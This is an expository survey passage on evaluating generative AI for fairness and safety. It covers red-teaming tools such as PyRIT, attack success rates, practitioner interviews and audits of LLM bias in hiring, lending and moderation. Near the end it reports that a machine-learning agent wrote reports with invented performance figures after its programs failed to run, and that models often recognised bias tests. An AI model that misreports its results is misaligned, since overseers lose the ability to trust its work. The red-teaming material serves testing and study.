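One applicant might ask the cover-letter chatbot, "Is a cover letter required for this job?" Another might ask, "Do I have to send a cover letter with my application?" The questions mean much the same, but turning the first into the second takes nine word edits. Replacing "required" with "useful" in the first question takes only one edit but changes its meaning. A limit of one edit would therefore allow the change in meaning and exclude the paraphrase. Comparing sentence embeddings might work better, but the embeddings come from another model, which can also get the meaning wrong.

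The correct class is just as unclear. "Yes, the advert asks for one" and "You'll need to include a letter" are equally good answers. If any change of wording counts as a failure, a chatbot that picks its words at random can fail even when the question is unchanged (ε = 0). The tester could make the task closed again by sorting the answers into "yes", "no" and "unclear", but there is no comparable way to sort whole cover letters.

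For many safety tests, the distance would be irrelevant even if someone could define it. Rando and colleagues explain that the distance limit for images exists because the right label depends on the picture. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an attack, since the correct label changes. But if a developer wants a chatbot never to produce a certain kind of harmful text, that requirement applies to every prompt, however far it is from any other. The attacker can then write anything, and the tester has to decide what counts as harmful.

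Rando and colleagues consider the counterargument that LLMs pose an easier problem than image classifiers, because the developer has to prevent a behaviour regardless of context, whereas a classifier has to stay accurate on every picture. They reply that the same harmful information can take many forms, so it's still hard to establish that a model will never provide it. They also acknowledge that researchers could study LLMs under artificial limits, such as a maximum number of changes to a sentence, but have mostly chosen the realistic problem.

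### From Counterfit to PyRIT

Microsoft has built tools for both robustness testing and red teaming. Counterfit began as a set of scripts for attacking individual models. The sample targets in its documentation include a credit fraud model, a film review classifier and digit recognition models. The tool groups its attacks by whether they work on text, images or tables.

When Microsoft released the Python Risk Identification Toolkit (PyRIT) in February 2024, it said that Counterfit still had value for traditional models but "did not meet our needs" for generative applications, because the underlying principles and possible threats had changed. Red teams now had to look for unfair or inaccurate content as well as security failures, the same attack could give different results on different runs, and products varied widely in design.

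*PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) notes that Fairlearn and InterpretML, an explanation toolkit, also lack support for attacks on generative models. This is true, but Fairlearn was not designed to run attacks of any kind.

| Part | Counterfit | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A narrow model, such as a fraud detector | A generative model or a whole application |
| Input | An existing row, image or text, which the tool alters | Prompts from a dataset or template, which the tool can rewrite or extend |
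| Success test | For evasion attacks, a change in the predicted class | A response that meets the tester's description of a failure |
| Scoring | Comparison of the model's outputs | A rule, a classifier or an LLM, which returns true or false, a rating or a category |
| Conversation memory | A log of attacks for later study | Stored conversations, which also help the tool write its next message |

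To check whether the cover-letter chatbot invents qualifications, for example, a tester could give PyRIT a set of résumés and requests and describe the failure as "the letter claims a qualification that is not in the résumé". PyRIT would send the requests to the chatbot, and an LLM scorer would mark each letter true if it matches that description and false if it doesn't. In a longer test, another LLM would read the conversation so far and write the next message. A component called an orchestrator coordinates these steps.

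Microsoft found that PyRIT's main benefit was speed. In one test of a Copilot product, the team generated several thousand prompts and scored the responses in hours instead of weeks. The announcement gives no accuracy figure for the scorer. Microsoft recommends using PyRIT to find areas that people should then investigate, not to replace manual testing.

### Lessons from more than 100 products

By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had completed over 80 operations covering more than 100 generative products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what the team learned. The evidence is the company's own experience, with five case studies and no controlled comparison of methods.

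One lesson Bullwinkel and colleagues draw from red teaming is that "you don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". A gradient shows how the output would respond to a small change in each part of the input, and many classical attacks use it to find the most damaging change. These attacks take a lot of computation and usually require full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't provide. The team found that simple, handwritten prompts often worked as well or better, especially when they exploited weaknesses in the product outside the model.

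This problem predates generative models. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2022 study of 100 web pages that had apparently evaded a phishing classifier, which found that the attackers had relied on simple visual edits. Some of Counterfit's attacks also need no gradients. The newer difficulty is that text consists of separate words, so a gradient may point to a change that no word would produce. Rando and colleagues cite 2024 work in which people found worse failures in LLMs than automated methods did.

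Bullwinkel and colleagues also insist that red teaming is different from safety benchmarking. A benchmark makes models easy to compare by testing them on the same dataset, but it measures only harms that somebody has already defined. Red teaming takes more human effort and can discover new harms. For instance, when newer LLMs seemed more persuasive than earlier chatbots, the team investigated whether scammers could use an LLM. A red team's findings can later become part of a benchmark.

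The context also affects what the team looks for, since the same LLM poses more risk when summarising patient records than when helping to write fiction. For chatbots that might talk to people in distress, the team worked with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for telling acceptable responses from risky ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider LLMs adequate for simple scoring tasks such as spotting hate speech, but less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine.

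Harms such as stereotyping are especially hard to measure. When a prompt produces a harmful response, the team may not know why, how often it would happen again, or whether everyone would agree that the response is harmful. An ordinary software vulnerability is usually reproducible and explainable, and its severity is easier to judge. These harms also don't require an attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when someone deliberately provokes it.

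In one case study, a team tested an image generator for gender bias. They wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without mentioning gender, generated 50 images for each prompt, and labelled each person's apparent gender by hand. This is close to measuring a selection rate. With 50 images, the 95% margin of error can reach 14 percentage points, so the test can reveal a strong stereotype but not a slight one.

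The last lesson is that the work of securing an AI system never ends. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if an LLM has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. The result doesn't mean that an attacker could easily find that prompt, so the practical aim is to make attacks take more resources than they are worth, through repeated rounds of testing and repair. Microsoft used this approach on its Phi-3 models.

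### What an attack success rate measures

A proof of robustness covers every input within ε of a given input, while a red team can report only on the prompts it tried. If a team sent 3,000 prompts randomly sampled from real use and saw no failures, it could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 0.1%. But red teamers choose prompts that seem likely to cause failures, and a real attacker will choose others, so this bound doesn't apply. PyRIT can help a team test for more of the possible failures, but nobody can say what percentage the team has covered, because there is no list of all of them.

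Teams often summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals they got the system to fulfil. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains why these rates are often not comparable. In one published test on Llama 2 13B, a new method had a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%. But the new method picked the most promising of 392 responses for each goal, while the older one had only one.

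Repeated attempts raise this rate, as they raise the toxicity probability. A goal with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts. The number of attempts can therefore matter more than the method. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered prompts to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The best specialised method in an earlier study reached 88%, although that study used a different judge.

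Some of those 160 "harmful" prompts were also fairly harmless, such as a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities. Errors by the judge that scores the responses distort the results further. In one of their examples, two systems that both fail half the time appear to fail 46% and 60% of the time, although the judge is 80% accurate on each.

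Chouldechova and colleagues accept red teaming as a search for examples. A single harmful response proves, without statistics, that the system can produce one. When systems are being compared, they want testers to define the goals, the number of attempts and the success criteria in advance, and to measure the judge's errors separately for each system. Even then, Rando and colleagues point out, a provider may change a commercial model without notice, so another team may be unable to repeat the test.

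Success is easier to define when an LLM acts as an agent, using software tools on someone's behalf. A tester can check whether the agent sent an email instead of judging a paragraph. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) describes RAMPART, a tool built on PyRIT that lets engineers turn a red team's findings into repeatable pass-or-fail tests. A test might require an action to be safe in at least 80% of runs. With ten runs, though, an agent that is safe 70% of the time would pass such a test about 38% of the time.

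### Old tests for parts of new systems

Generative products often contain ordinary classifiers, such as a filter that blocks certain prompts or checks images before users see them. These have a fixed set of classes, so the older robustness tests still apply. ART, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, suits an image filter well because pixel differences give a usable measure of how much an image has changed. For a text filter, the tester still has to check that each altered text keeps its original meaning. The same tests apply to scorers that are classifiers. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that red teams that ignore components such as input filters will probably miss important weaknesses, but a robust filter doesn't make the whole product safe.

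Counterfit appears to be dormant. According to a March 2025 record from the software index ecosyste.ms, its last code update was on 4 October 2023, although Microsoft had not formally archived the project.

ART is still in use, with development focused on conventional models. pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page shows 27,716 downloads in 30 days, including automated ones, and lists version 1.20.1 from July 2025 as the latest. Version 1.20.0 mainly added a new robustness score and support for newer object-detection models, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page lists a critical vulnerability in how one component of ART loads model files, which makes it unsafe to load untrusted files in versions up to 1.20.1.

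PyRIT is under active development. Microsoft's *PyRIT* page lists version 1.2.1 and describes a Python library, a command-line scanner and a graphical interface. The toolkit can connect to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, or test a complete application through a web browser. Microsoft (2025) has built it into the AI Red Teaming Agent in Foundry, its platform for developing AI applications.

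## What practitioners who evaluate generative systems report

Microsoft's red team built PyRIT because Counterfit no longer suited the products the team had to test. Practitioners elsewhere also describe giving up on public tools and making their own. But most of the tools they rejected were designed for language, and several for language models, so newer tools aren't necessarily usable.

### Public tests that practitioners rejected

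*Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews conducted between June and August 2024 with 12 people who evaluated LLM-based systems for representational harms such as stereotyping. Six worked for large technology companies, three for AI start-ups, two for large companies in other industries and one for a non-profit. The systems they evaluated included search engines, chatbots and moderation tools.

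The participants knew of many public instruments (datasets, metrics, benchmarks and classifiers), including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which test language models for stereotypes, and Llama Guard, a model that detects unsafe text. But no more than two of the 12 participants used any one instrument. All 12 had rejected at least one because it didn't measure what they wanted or didn't fit their product, and five said such problems ruled out every public instrument.

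A common objection, raised by seven participants, was that the designers had never clearly defined the harm, which makes it impossible to say how well an instrument measures it. Others found errors in the data. One participant found that many examples in a dataset for measuring gender bias in hate-speech detectors merely contained gendered words. Another said every public benchmark the team used had a few rows that made no sense, which cast doubt on the rest.

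Even an accurate test could be unsuitable for the product. One participant, whose system was meant for workplace use, needed workplace scenarios, but the available tests contained general conversation. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), an earlier paper on the same interviews, mentions datasets that label a text as hate speech without recording which group it targets. Without that information, the equivalent of column A in the hiring table, an evaluator can't use the labels to compare groups.

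Half of the participants were uncomfortable using any public benchmark because of contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test. The firm in the hiring example can keep some applicants out of its training data and test the model on them, but a company that uses someone else's LLM usually can't check what the model was trained on, because developers seldom disclose their training data. Some participants found a suitable public benchmark but used it only as inspiration for a private one.

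Six participants had trouble interpreting the scores. One described getting a number and having to ask "when will this number become problematic?" Aequitas offers a crude default answer, the 80% rule, but no such convention exists for a stereotype score of 0.3. Harvey and colleagues suggest that designers publish the scores of known datasets for comparison, which would show whether 0.3 is unusually high but not whether it is acceptable.

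Five participants said they gave low priority to measuring harms they had no clear way to reduce, so some harms went unmeasured. Skipping the measurement saves time, but it leaves the company with no evidence of how common the harm is, and so less reason to look for a remedy.

None of the participants reported rejecting an instrument because its results were unstable, even though researchers have documented that small changes in wording can change results substantially. Harvey and colleagues suspect that practitioners ruled out most instruments for other reasons before instability became an issue. If so, a better-fitting benchmark could still mislead them with unstable results.

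The participants had similar difficulties with tests for other abstract qualities, such as disinformation and whether a text is legal. One participant made an exception for things anyone can observe directly, such as whether a system outputs phone numbers. A chatbot's output is free text in both cases, but people can agree on what a phone number is. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from the concept being measured, and it would remain even if a person had written the text.

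The sample probably over-represents people who had run into trouble. Harvey and colleagues got one interview from emailing 73 practitioners they didn't know, and found their other interviewees through personal contacts, social media and referrals. Many people declined because of confidentiality agreements. Harvey and colleagues say their findings can't show how common these problems are among practitioners in general.

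The interviewers also asked about seven possible problems from a prepared list, including validity, fit and interpretability, and this prompting may have increased the number of complaints about each. But nobody gave stability, which was also on the list, as a reason for rejecting an instrument, so the participants weren't simply agreeing with every suggestion.

### Obstacles inside the company

Some participants had to reject instruments that might have worked. One company had promised its customers not to disclose their data, so sending it to an outside scoring service was a security problem. Another participant's team created its own version of a dataset because the licence didn't allow the team to use the original. Others built new tests because they had no time to search for existing ones.

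One participant's organisation preferred to test an LLM like ordinary software, with a small set of cases that a system must pass before release, which the participant described as "the 30 cases that should not fail if we change anything". Public benchmarks may contain thousands of questions without indicating which 30 matter most to a particular product. In the earlier paper, four of the 12 participants thought software-testing methods might give them the assurances they needed.

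A test of 30 cases can warn a team that a new prompt or model has broken something, but because output is random, an unchanged system can fail too. If it passes each case 99% of the time, and the cases are independent, it will fail at least one in about 26% of test runs. The team has to repeat the failed cases or allow a certain failure rate, as Microsoft's RAMPART does. Thirty cases are also far too few to reveal a modest difference between groups.

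Four participants said they had limited incentives to measure representational harms, especially compared with problems such as poor service. According to the earlier paper, some colleagues thought modern models were so unlikely to produce demeaning text that measuring it was a waste of effort. They may be right about slurs, but a company that looked only for insults would have missed the difference between the reference letters for Kelly and Joseph, which contained nothing demeaning.

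### What product teams do instead

For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025 about how they evaluated LLM products. The participants included researchers, designers, software engineers, data scientists and marketing staff, in organisations of fewer than five people to more than 500. Their products included a system for transcribing clinical conversations, a voice interface for cars and a creative writing assistant. Most used other companies' models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send prompts and receive responses without access to the model itself.

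Some participants consulted public leaderboards to narrow their choice of model, but none used large general benchmark suites to evaluate a finished product. One called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for that purpose. They relied mainly on people:

| Method | Participants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User feedback | 17 | Ratings in the app, or watching people use the product |
| Expert review | 15 | Lawyers checking legal accuracy |
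| Automated tests | 13 | Accuracy scores, or an LLM judge |
| "Vibe checks" | 12 | A designer trying prompts and judging the responses by feel |

Vibe checks can be fairly methodical. The developer of the writing assistant ran similar prompts for different characters, judged whether the results sounded like real people, and recorded scores out of ten in a spreadsheet. Simple user ratings were less informative. A participant who worked on legal research pointed out that a thumbs-down doesn't show which of many possible mistakes the system made.

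Van der Maden and colleagues argue that these informal methods are necessary adaptations to LLMs, which teams should make more systematic rather than try to replace. This is convincing for qualities such as whether dialogue sounds natural, but less so for fairness. If 4% of the cover letters for one group and 8% of those for another contain a stereotype, a designer who reads 25 letters for each group will find, on average, one such letter in the first set and two in the second. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance. The 19 participants were also describing their own work, and their accounts don't show how many problems their vibe checks missed.

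A lack of resources doesn't fully explain the reliance on manual work. Van der Maden and colleagues cite an earlier study of teams at Microsoft, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which only 36.3% reported having proper evaluation mechanisms. These teams had far more support than a five-person start-up, and Microsoft develops its own responsible-AI tools.

### Results that don't lead to a repair

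Seventeen of the 19 practitioners had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements, a problem van der Maden and colleagues call the "results-actionability gap".

Sometimes the result was too vague to guide a fix. One team showed a chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The developers hadn't noticed this and agreed it needed fixing, but they couldn't tell from her reaction whether to change the tone, the persona, the response length or the whole structure of the conversation.

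A precise score can be just as unhelpful. One participant asked what her team would do if the product scored 0.5 for groundedness, which measures whether the source documents support the answers. The best reply she got was "we'll monitor for trends", and nobody would say whether the company would withdraw the product over a bad score. The team had chosen groundedness partly because it was the measure colleagues objected to least.

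Faults in LLM products are hard to diagnose because they may come from the model, the prompt, the decoding settings, the document retrieval step, or a combination of them. Suppose the cover-letter chatbot has three prompts, three temperatures, four retrieval settings and two models. Testing every combination takes 72 evaluations. Testing one baseline and then changing one setting at a time takes nine. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend the second approach, though it can miss faults that appear only when two settings change together. They also recommend planning evaluations from the start and keeping records of what worked. These recommendations come from practitioners' accounts and related work, and the study didn't test whether they help.

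Tabular toolkits connect measurements more directly to fixes. Lowering group B's threshold in the hiring model may be a bad or even illegal remedy, but its effect on the selection rate is easy to predict. The chatbot has no comparable threshold that developers could adjust to make it less patronising.

### Dissatisfaction with explanation and governance tools

For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people from industry and five academics about explanation methods between December 2023 and September 2024. Eight had used SHAP-based methods and seven had used LIME, for tasks such as detecting hate speech and matching résumés to jobs. Eleven of the 15 said their methods didn't meet their needs.

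Most of the tasks were classification, so text generation can't be the main cause of this dissatisfaction. Participants complained that explanations were hard to evaluate, that different audiences needed different explanations, and that some libraries were poorly maintained. They also considered the usual methods infeasible for LLMs because of the models' size and complexity, and wanted the existing frameworks, which covered a fixed set of classification tasks, extended to text generation.

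IBM's ICX360, described in a paper after these interviews ended, provides some of what the participants asked for. Its MExGen method needs only a few hundred model calls to explain one summary, so the number of calls may now be less of an obstacle. But the user still has to choose a scalarizer and judge whether the explanation is good. The study had only 15 participants, so it can't show how common these views are. Of the 94 people originally contacted, 14 were interested in taking part, and the other participant came through a referral.

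Governance staff, who check that a company's models meet its own rules and the law, had some of the same complaints. *Understanding Industry Practitioners' Experiences in Generative AI Governance* (Do, Babbar and colleagues, 2025) analysed interviews with ten people who developed, validated or monitored models. Seven were dissatisfied with the evaluations and metrics in their current tools, and five said the tools had few or no explanation features. Five needed information about a model's design, training or data, which suppliers of proprietary models often withhold.

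Much of the work still depended on individual judgement. One participant who tested models with prompts could easily recognise a violent or clearly biased response, but relied on "my own moral compass" for less obvious cases. Another, at a financial technology firm, said that policies on disparate impact were vague and that larger banks faced more of them, so someone had to decide how much governance a model needed. AIF360 already included a formula for disparate impact, but it had never settled what the law required.

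The study used a small, narrow sample. Eight of the ten participants worked for organisations with more than 5,000 people, and at least two worked on prediction or classification: one on healthcare costs and one on sentiment analysis. Do and colleagues, who work at IBM, also showed participants a mock-up of a governance tool. All ten liked it, but liking a mock-up in an interview is weak evidence that a finished tool would solve their problems.

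### Old complaints and new ones

Many of these complaints are familiar from fairness work on mostly conventional models. The next table compares them with what people said in the Fairlearn and AIF360 study, the early trials of Aequitas, and the interviews by Boufaied and colleagues.

| Complaint | Conventional models | Generative systems |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | 14 of 24 survey respondents would look for the fastest solution | Some teams wrote their own tests because they had no time to search |
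| Weak incentives | 16 of 26 practitioners put missing features ahead of fairness | 4 of 12 had limited incentives to measure representational harms |
| Unclear definitions | Aequitas users had too many metrics and no guidance | 7 of 12 found that instruments didn't clearly define the harm |
| Poor fit | AIF360 was hard to apply without a yes-or-no prediction | General tests didn't match the product |
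| Contamination | A team can usually keep its own test data separate | 6 of 12 distrusted public benchmarks |
| Limited access to the model | Most developers in public projects had the training data and process | 5 of 10 needed details that suppliers often withhold |

The first three complaints have little to do with whether a model is generative. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, most of them about conventional machine learning, and report that more than 120 describe responsible-AI work as a low priority compared with other development. A company that won't give its staff time to audit a loan model is unlikely to give them time to audit a chatbot. Better software could reduce the time an audit takes, but it wouldn't make managers care about the result.

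Responsible-AI toolkits were already a poor fit for some systems before generative models, which make the problem worse. The review describes practitioners who build conversational systems and struggle to use existing toolkits to assess toxic answers, emotional manipulation or an inappropriate tone. They want to evaluate whole dialogues and check whether a chatbot keeps a consistent persona, which fairness libraries built for classification don't support. Practitioners who work on recommendation systems and self-driving cars also want specialised tools. LangFair lets users supply their own prompts, which addresses the mismatch between public tests and a particular product, but it doesn't settle what counts as a stereotype.

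Contamination has an older counterpart in data leakage, where test rows accidentally end up in the training data. A team with its own training data, however, can search it for the duplicates. Buyers of proprietary scoring models already could not inspect them, but many more product teams now build on a model that another company trained.

A company that rents a model through an API can run Fairlearn's MetricFrame on the model's yes-or-no answers, but reweighing, adversarial debiasing and edits to the model's activations all need access that the API doesn't give. The company may therefore be able to measure a gap between groups but not use these methods to reduce it.

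The necessary data may also be split between companies. Deng and colleagues describe cases in which a provider wants to check its system for bias, but the application developer has the sensitive user data and may know little about how the provider built the model. For the cover-letter chatbot, the hiring firm might know each applicant's group while the model's supplier controls the training. Neither could fully audit and repair the system alone, and privacy rules might prevent them from combining what they have.

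Companies also have less control over model updates when they rent an LLM. They could usually choose when to retrain a loan model and test the new version first, whereas an LLM supplier can change its model on its own schedule. The interviews contain less direct evidence about such updates than about contamination, although one of the 19 product practitioners used vibe checks partly to decide what to do when the next model came out.

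### What interviews can show about causes

An interview can be good evidence of why someone made a particular decision. If an engineer says a customer agreement stopped her from sending data to an outside tool, it probably did. But without the agreement, she might still have rejected the tool for poor accuracy.

Interviews are weaker evidence that the move to generative models caused a complaint. Interviewers in the older studies mostly asked about unfair decisions by predictive models, while Harvey and colleagues asked about stereotypes and demeaning language. The studies also involved different people, companies and years. Any of these differences could explain why one group complained about something that the other didn't mention. The samples are also small in both groups. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) describes an interview study of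 fairness toolkits with 20 practitioners, about the same size as the study of LLM products.

Deng and colleagues describe a study by Vaast that interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, which avoids comparing different groups of people. The practitioners thought that people had come to take AI ethics more seriously. But between the two rounds, ChatGPT was released, new regulation was introduced, and the practitioners gained three more years of experience, so even this design can't isolate the effect of generative AI.

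Some causes are technical and don't depend on what practitioners believe. A generated cover letter has no recorded correct answer to compare it with, and a customer who can't see a model's training data can't check whether it contains the test questions. The interviews show that some of these problems hinder real work, but they can't show how much more practitioners would use public tools if the problems were solved and the deadlines and incentives stayed the same.

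An experiment could get closer to an answer by having practitioners audit two parts of the same hiring product: a model that selects applicants and a chatbot that writes their cover letters. Researchers would set the same time limit for each audit and randomise the order. They could also plant known faults in both parts and count how many the practitioners found, which none of these interviews could measure.

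## Where tabular tools and methods still work

The hiring firm's selection model could be an LLM that answers only "select" or "reject". That is a closed task, so the firm can calculate selection rates and error rates as in the original hiring example, even if the same LLM also writes the cover letters. Whether the older metrics apply depends on the task. They work whenever an LLM chooses from a fixed list, for instance when it approves loans or flags abusive posts.

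### An early test on tabular data

*Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML* (Liu, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on three datasets long used in fairness research, covering census incomes, German credit records and criminal reoffending. The researchers wrote each row as text, such as "age: 24" and "occupation: Sales", and asked the model to choose between two answers.

On the census data, GPT-3.5 predicted a high income for women 40 percentage points less often than for men. Among people who had high incomes, it correctly identified women 48 points less often than men. Deleting the sex column reduced these gaps to 29 and 27 points, so much of the difference came from other columns or from what GPT-3.5 had learned about the world. A random forest and a small neural network trained on the same data had smaller gaps.

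GPT-3.5 showed almost no gap between groups on the credit data, but only because it rated nearly everyone a good risk. Its accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. Demographic parity can't detect this failure in an LLM or in a conventional classifier.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and these numbers say little about current models. The metrics, however, needed no changes at all.

### Audits of hiring decisions

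Later audits mostly use matched applications that differ only in a cue to the applicant's group. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) asked 14 LLMs to answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to call fictitious candidates for a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. A similar test for gender covered 13 of the models. The table gives the gaps in callback rates for five of the models, in percentage points.

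| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured White candidates. The 13 models from 2024 or later either favoured Black candidates or had no clear gap. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, although the older generation includes only one model.

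Another audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found even less difference between groups. It sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the average shortlisting rate was 56%, and the rates for Black and White names differed by about 0.2 percentage points. These results don't show that the models are fair, because the audit used only 12 basic profiles for each type of decision and a name is a weak cue.

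Results can also depend on which decision the auditor measures. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five mostly older LLMs on male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The models estimated average salaries 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions in every test, but the jobs they recommended tilted only slightly towards management for men. Part of the salary gap came from descriptions the researchers had added along with the names, such as "technical" for men and "understanding" for women.

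Matched pairs isolate the effect of a cue, but they don't show how many people from each group a firm will select, because real applicants also differ in experience and education. The firm still needs the selection rates of its own applicants for that.

### Lending and content moderation

The gaps were much larger in mortgage decisions. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real applications from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They made a second version of each by replacing the neighbourhood's details with those of a mostly White neighbourhood that had a similar average income and was in the same metropolitan area. Four small open LLMs then approved or denied both versions.

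Three of the four models denied the original applications significantly more often than the altered ones. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the altered ones. The ratio of approval rates was about 0.69, below the 0.8 threshold in Aequitas.

The fourth model, Mistral 7B, had almost no gap in its decisions. But when it denied both versions of an application, it tended to give more reasons for denying the original, and the difference was significant in 12 of the 15 combinations of state and group. The reasons came from a standard list of nine codes, so Agarwal and colleagues could count them. If the model had explained each denial in its own words, they would have needed a scorer.

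Real lenders had denied all of these applications, so the rates don't describe borrowers in general. The prompts also stated the percentage of minority residents in the neighbourhood, which a careful lender might leave out.

Error rates apply in the same way to content moderation. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four LLMs on 421 sentence templates, each filled in with seven groups. People had already labelled the sentences as hateful or harmless. From each group's error rate, Wang and Song subtracted the average error rate for the other six groups on the same templates.

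All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless text) above 95%. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Giving the models a definition of hate speech that named sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap. Differences in false positives mostly disappeared when Wang and Song compared identical sentences. Those differences came from reclaimed slurs, which the full test set included for only some groups.

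### What still differs from a tabular model

The wording of the instructions still matters. Agarwal and colleagues tried three anti-bias instructions, one of which told the models to ignore neighbourhood demographics. None reduced the gaps consistently, and some made them larger. An audit's results therefore apply only to the prompt tested, and the firm has to repeat the audit after changing the instructions.

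The order of the applications can matter too, so a firm that lists applicants alphabetically could favour those whose names come early in the alphabet. In the study by Vohra and Ravikiran, the first candidate on a list ranked 0.11 places higher on average. This was about twice the largest effect for any racial group, although the difference between the two was within the margin of error.

LLMs can also recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models several copies of one application with different names, and later asked what the request was for. The models described it as a bias or fairness test 89% of the time. They ranked all the copies equally, but they also did so when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The ties therefore don't prove that the models were hiding a preference, though such a test can't reveal one either. Mixing candidates of different quality made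 the purpose much less obvious.

Model updates can reverse a result. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap. But an audit that uses a closed task is easy to rerun, because nobody has to score any text.

Cues to group membership are harder to deal with. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) created nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore, listing languages, hobbies, activities and volunteering. The LLMs they tested could identify the applicants' ethnicity almost perfectly. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 out of 1 with all the cues and 0.13 without the languages. Across 18 models, hiring decisions tended to favour résumés with cues associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical cues, so ordinary résumés may reveal less.

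The firm could remove most of these cues by extracting years of experience and test scores and giving the LLM only those. This would restore the columns of the hiring table but discard most of the information that made an LLM worth using.

Different demographic cues may not measure the same bias. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that, across that study's 14.8 million prompts, the choice of cue could change both the size and the direction of the measured bias.

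### When an AI agent builds the classifier

Auditors can also use tabular metrics to evaluate generated code. Some AI agents write, run and revise programs that train machine-learning models. The program is open-ended output, but the model it trains returns a class or a score, so an auditor can judge the agent's work by the trained model's errors.

*Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter, 2026) tests two agents, AIDE and MLZero, on building a skin cancer classifier, given about 17,000 images labelled with skin tone. The researchers evaluated the classifiers on 656 other images using the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random malignant case a higher score than a random benign one. Guessing gives 0.5. The fairness measure was the difference in AUC between the skin-tone groups with the best and worst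 results.

The instructions came in four versions. The first didn't mention fairness, the second added a request to be fair across skin tones, the third specified the AUC gap as the measure, and the fourth also suggested remedies such as reweighting. Each agent ran seven times with each version.

With the vague request, none of AIDE's programs used the skin-tone column. With the third version of the request, three of seven programs correctly measured fairness and tried to improve it, and with the fourth, all seven did. MLZero reweighted the skin-tone groups in only two of seven runs, even with the fourth version.

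These efforts did not make the classifiers fairer. For the darkest skin tones, performance was often close to guessing, and giving those images more weight didn't fix it. The agents' classifiers were less accurate and less fair than experts' classifiers, and their AUC was at least 10 points below that of a panel of dermatologists.

A bug also stopped some of AIDE's programs from running, but the agent still wrote reports with invented performance figures. An auditor therefore has to compute the metrics independently, on data the agent has never seen.

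The experiment covered one medical task, and the agents used models such as GPT-4.1, which are now old. Newer agents may do better, but the same test would apply to them.

### What survives without the code

Reporting results by slice is useful whatever software produces them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4.2 million applications that the company pymetrics had screened. The company's conventional models scored applicants on their performance in online games. Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the 80% rule.

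US employment guidelines apply the rule to each job separately, however. Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. The usual test statistic is

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

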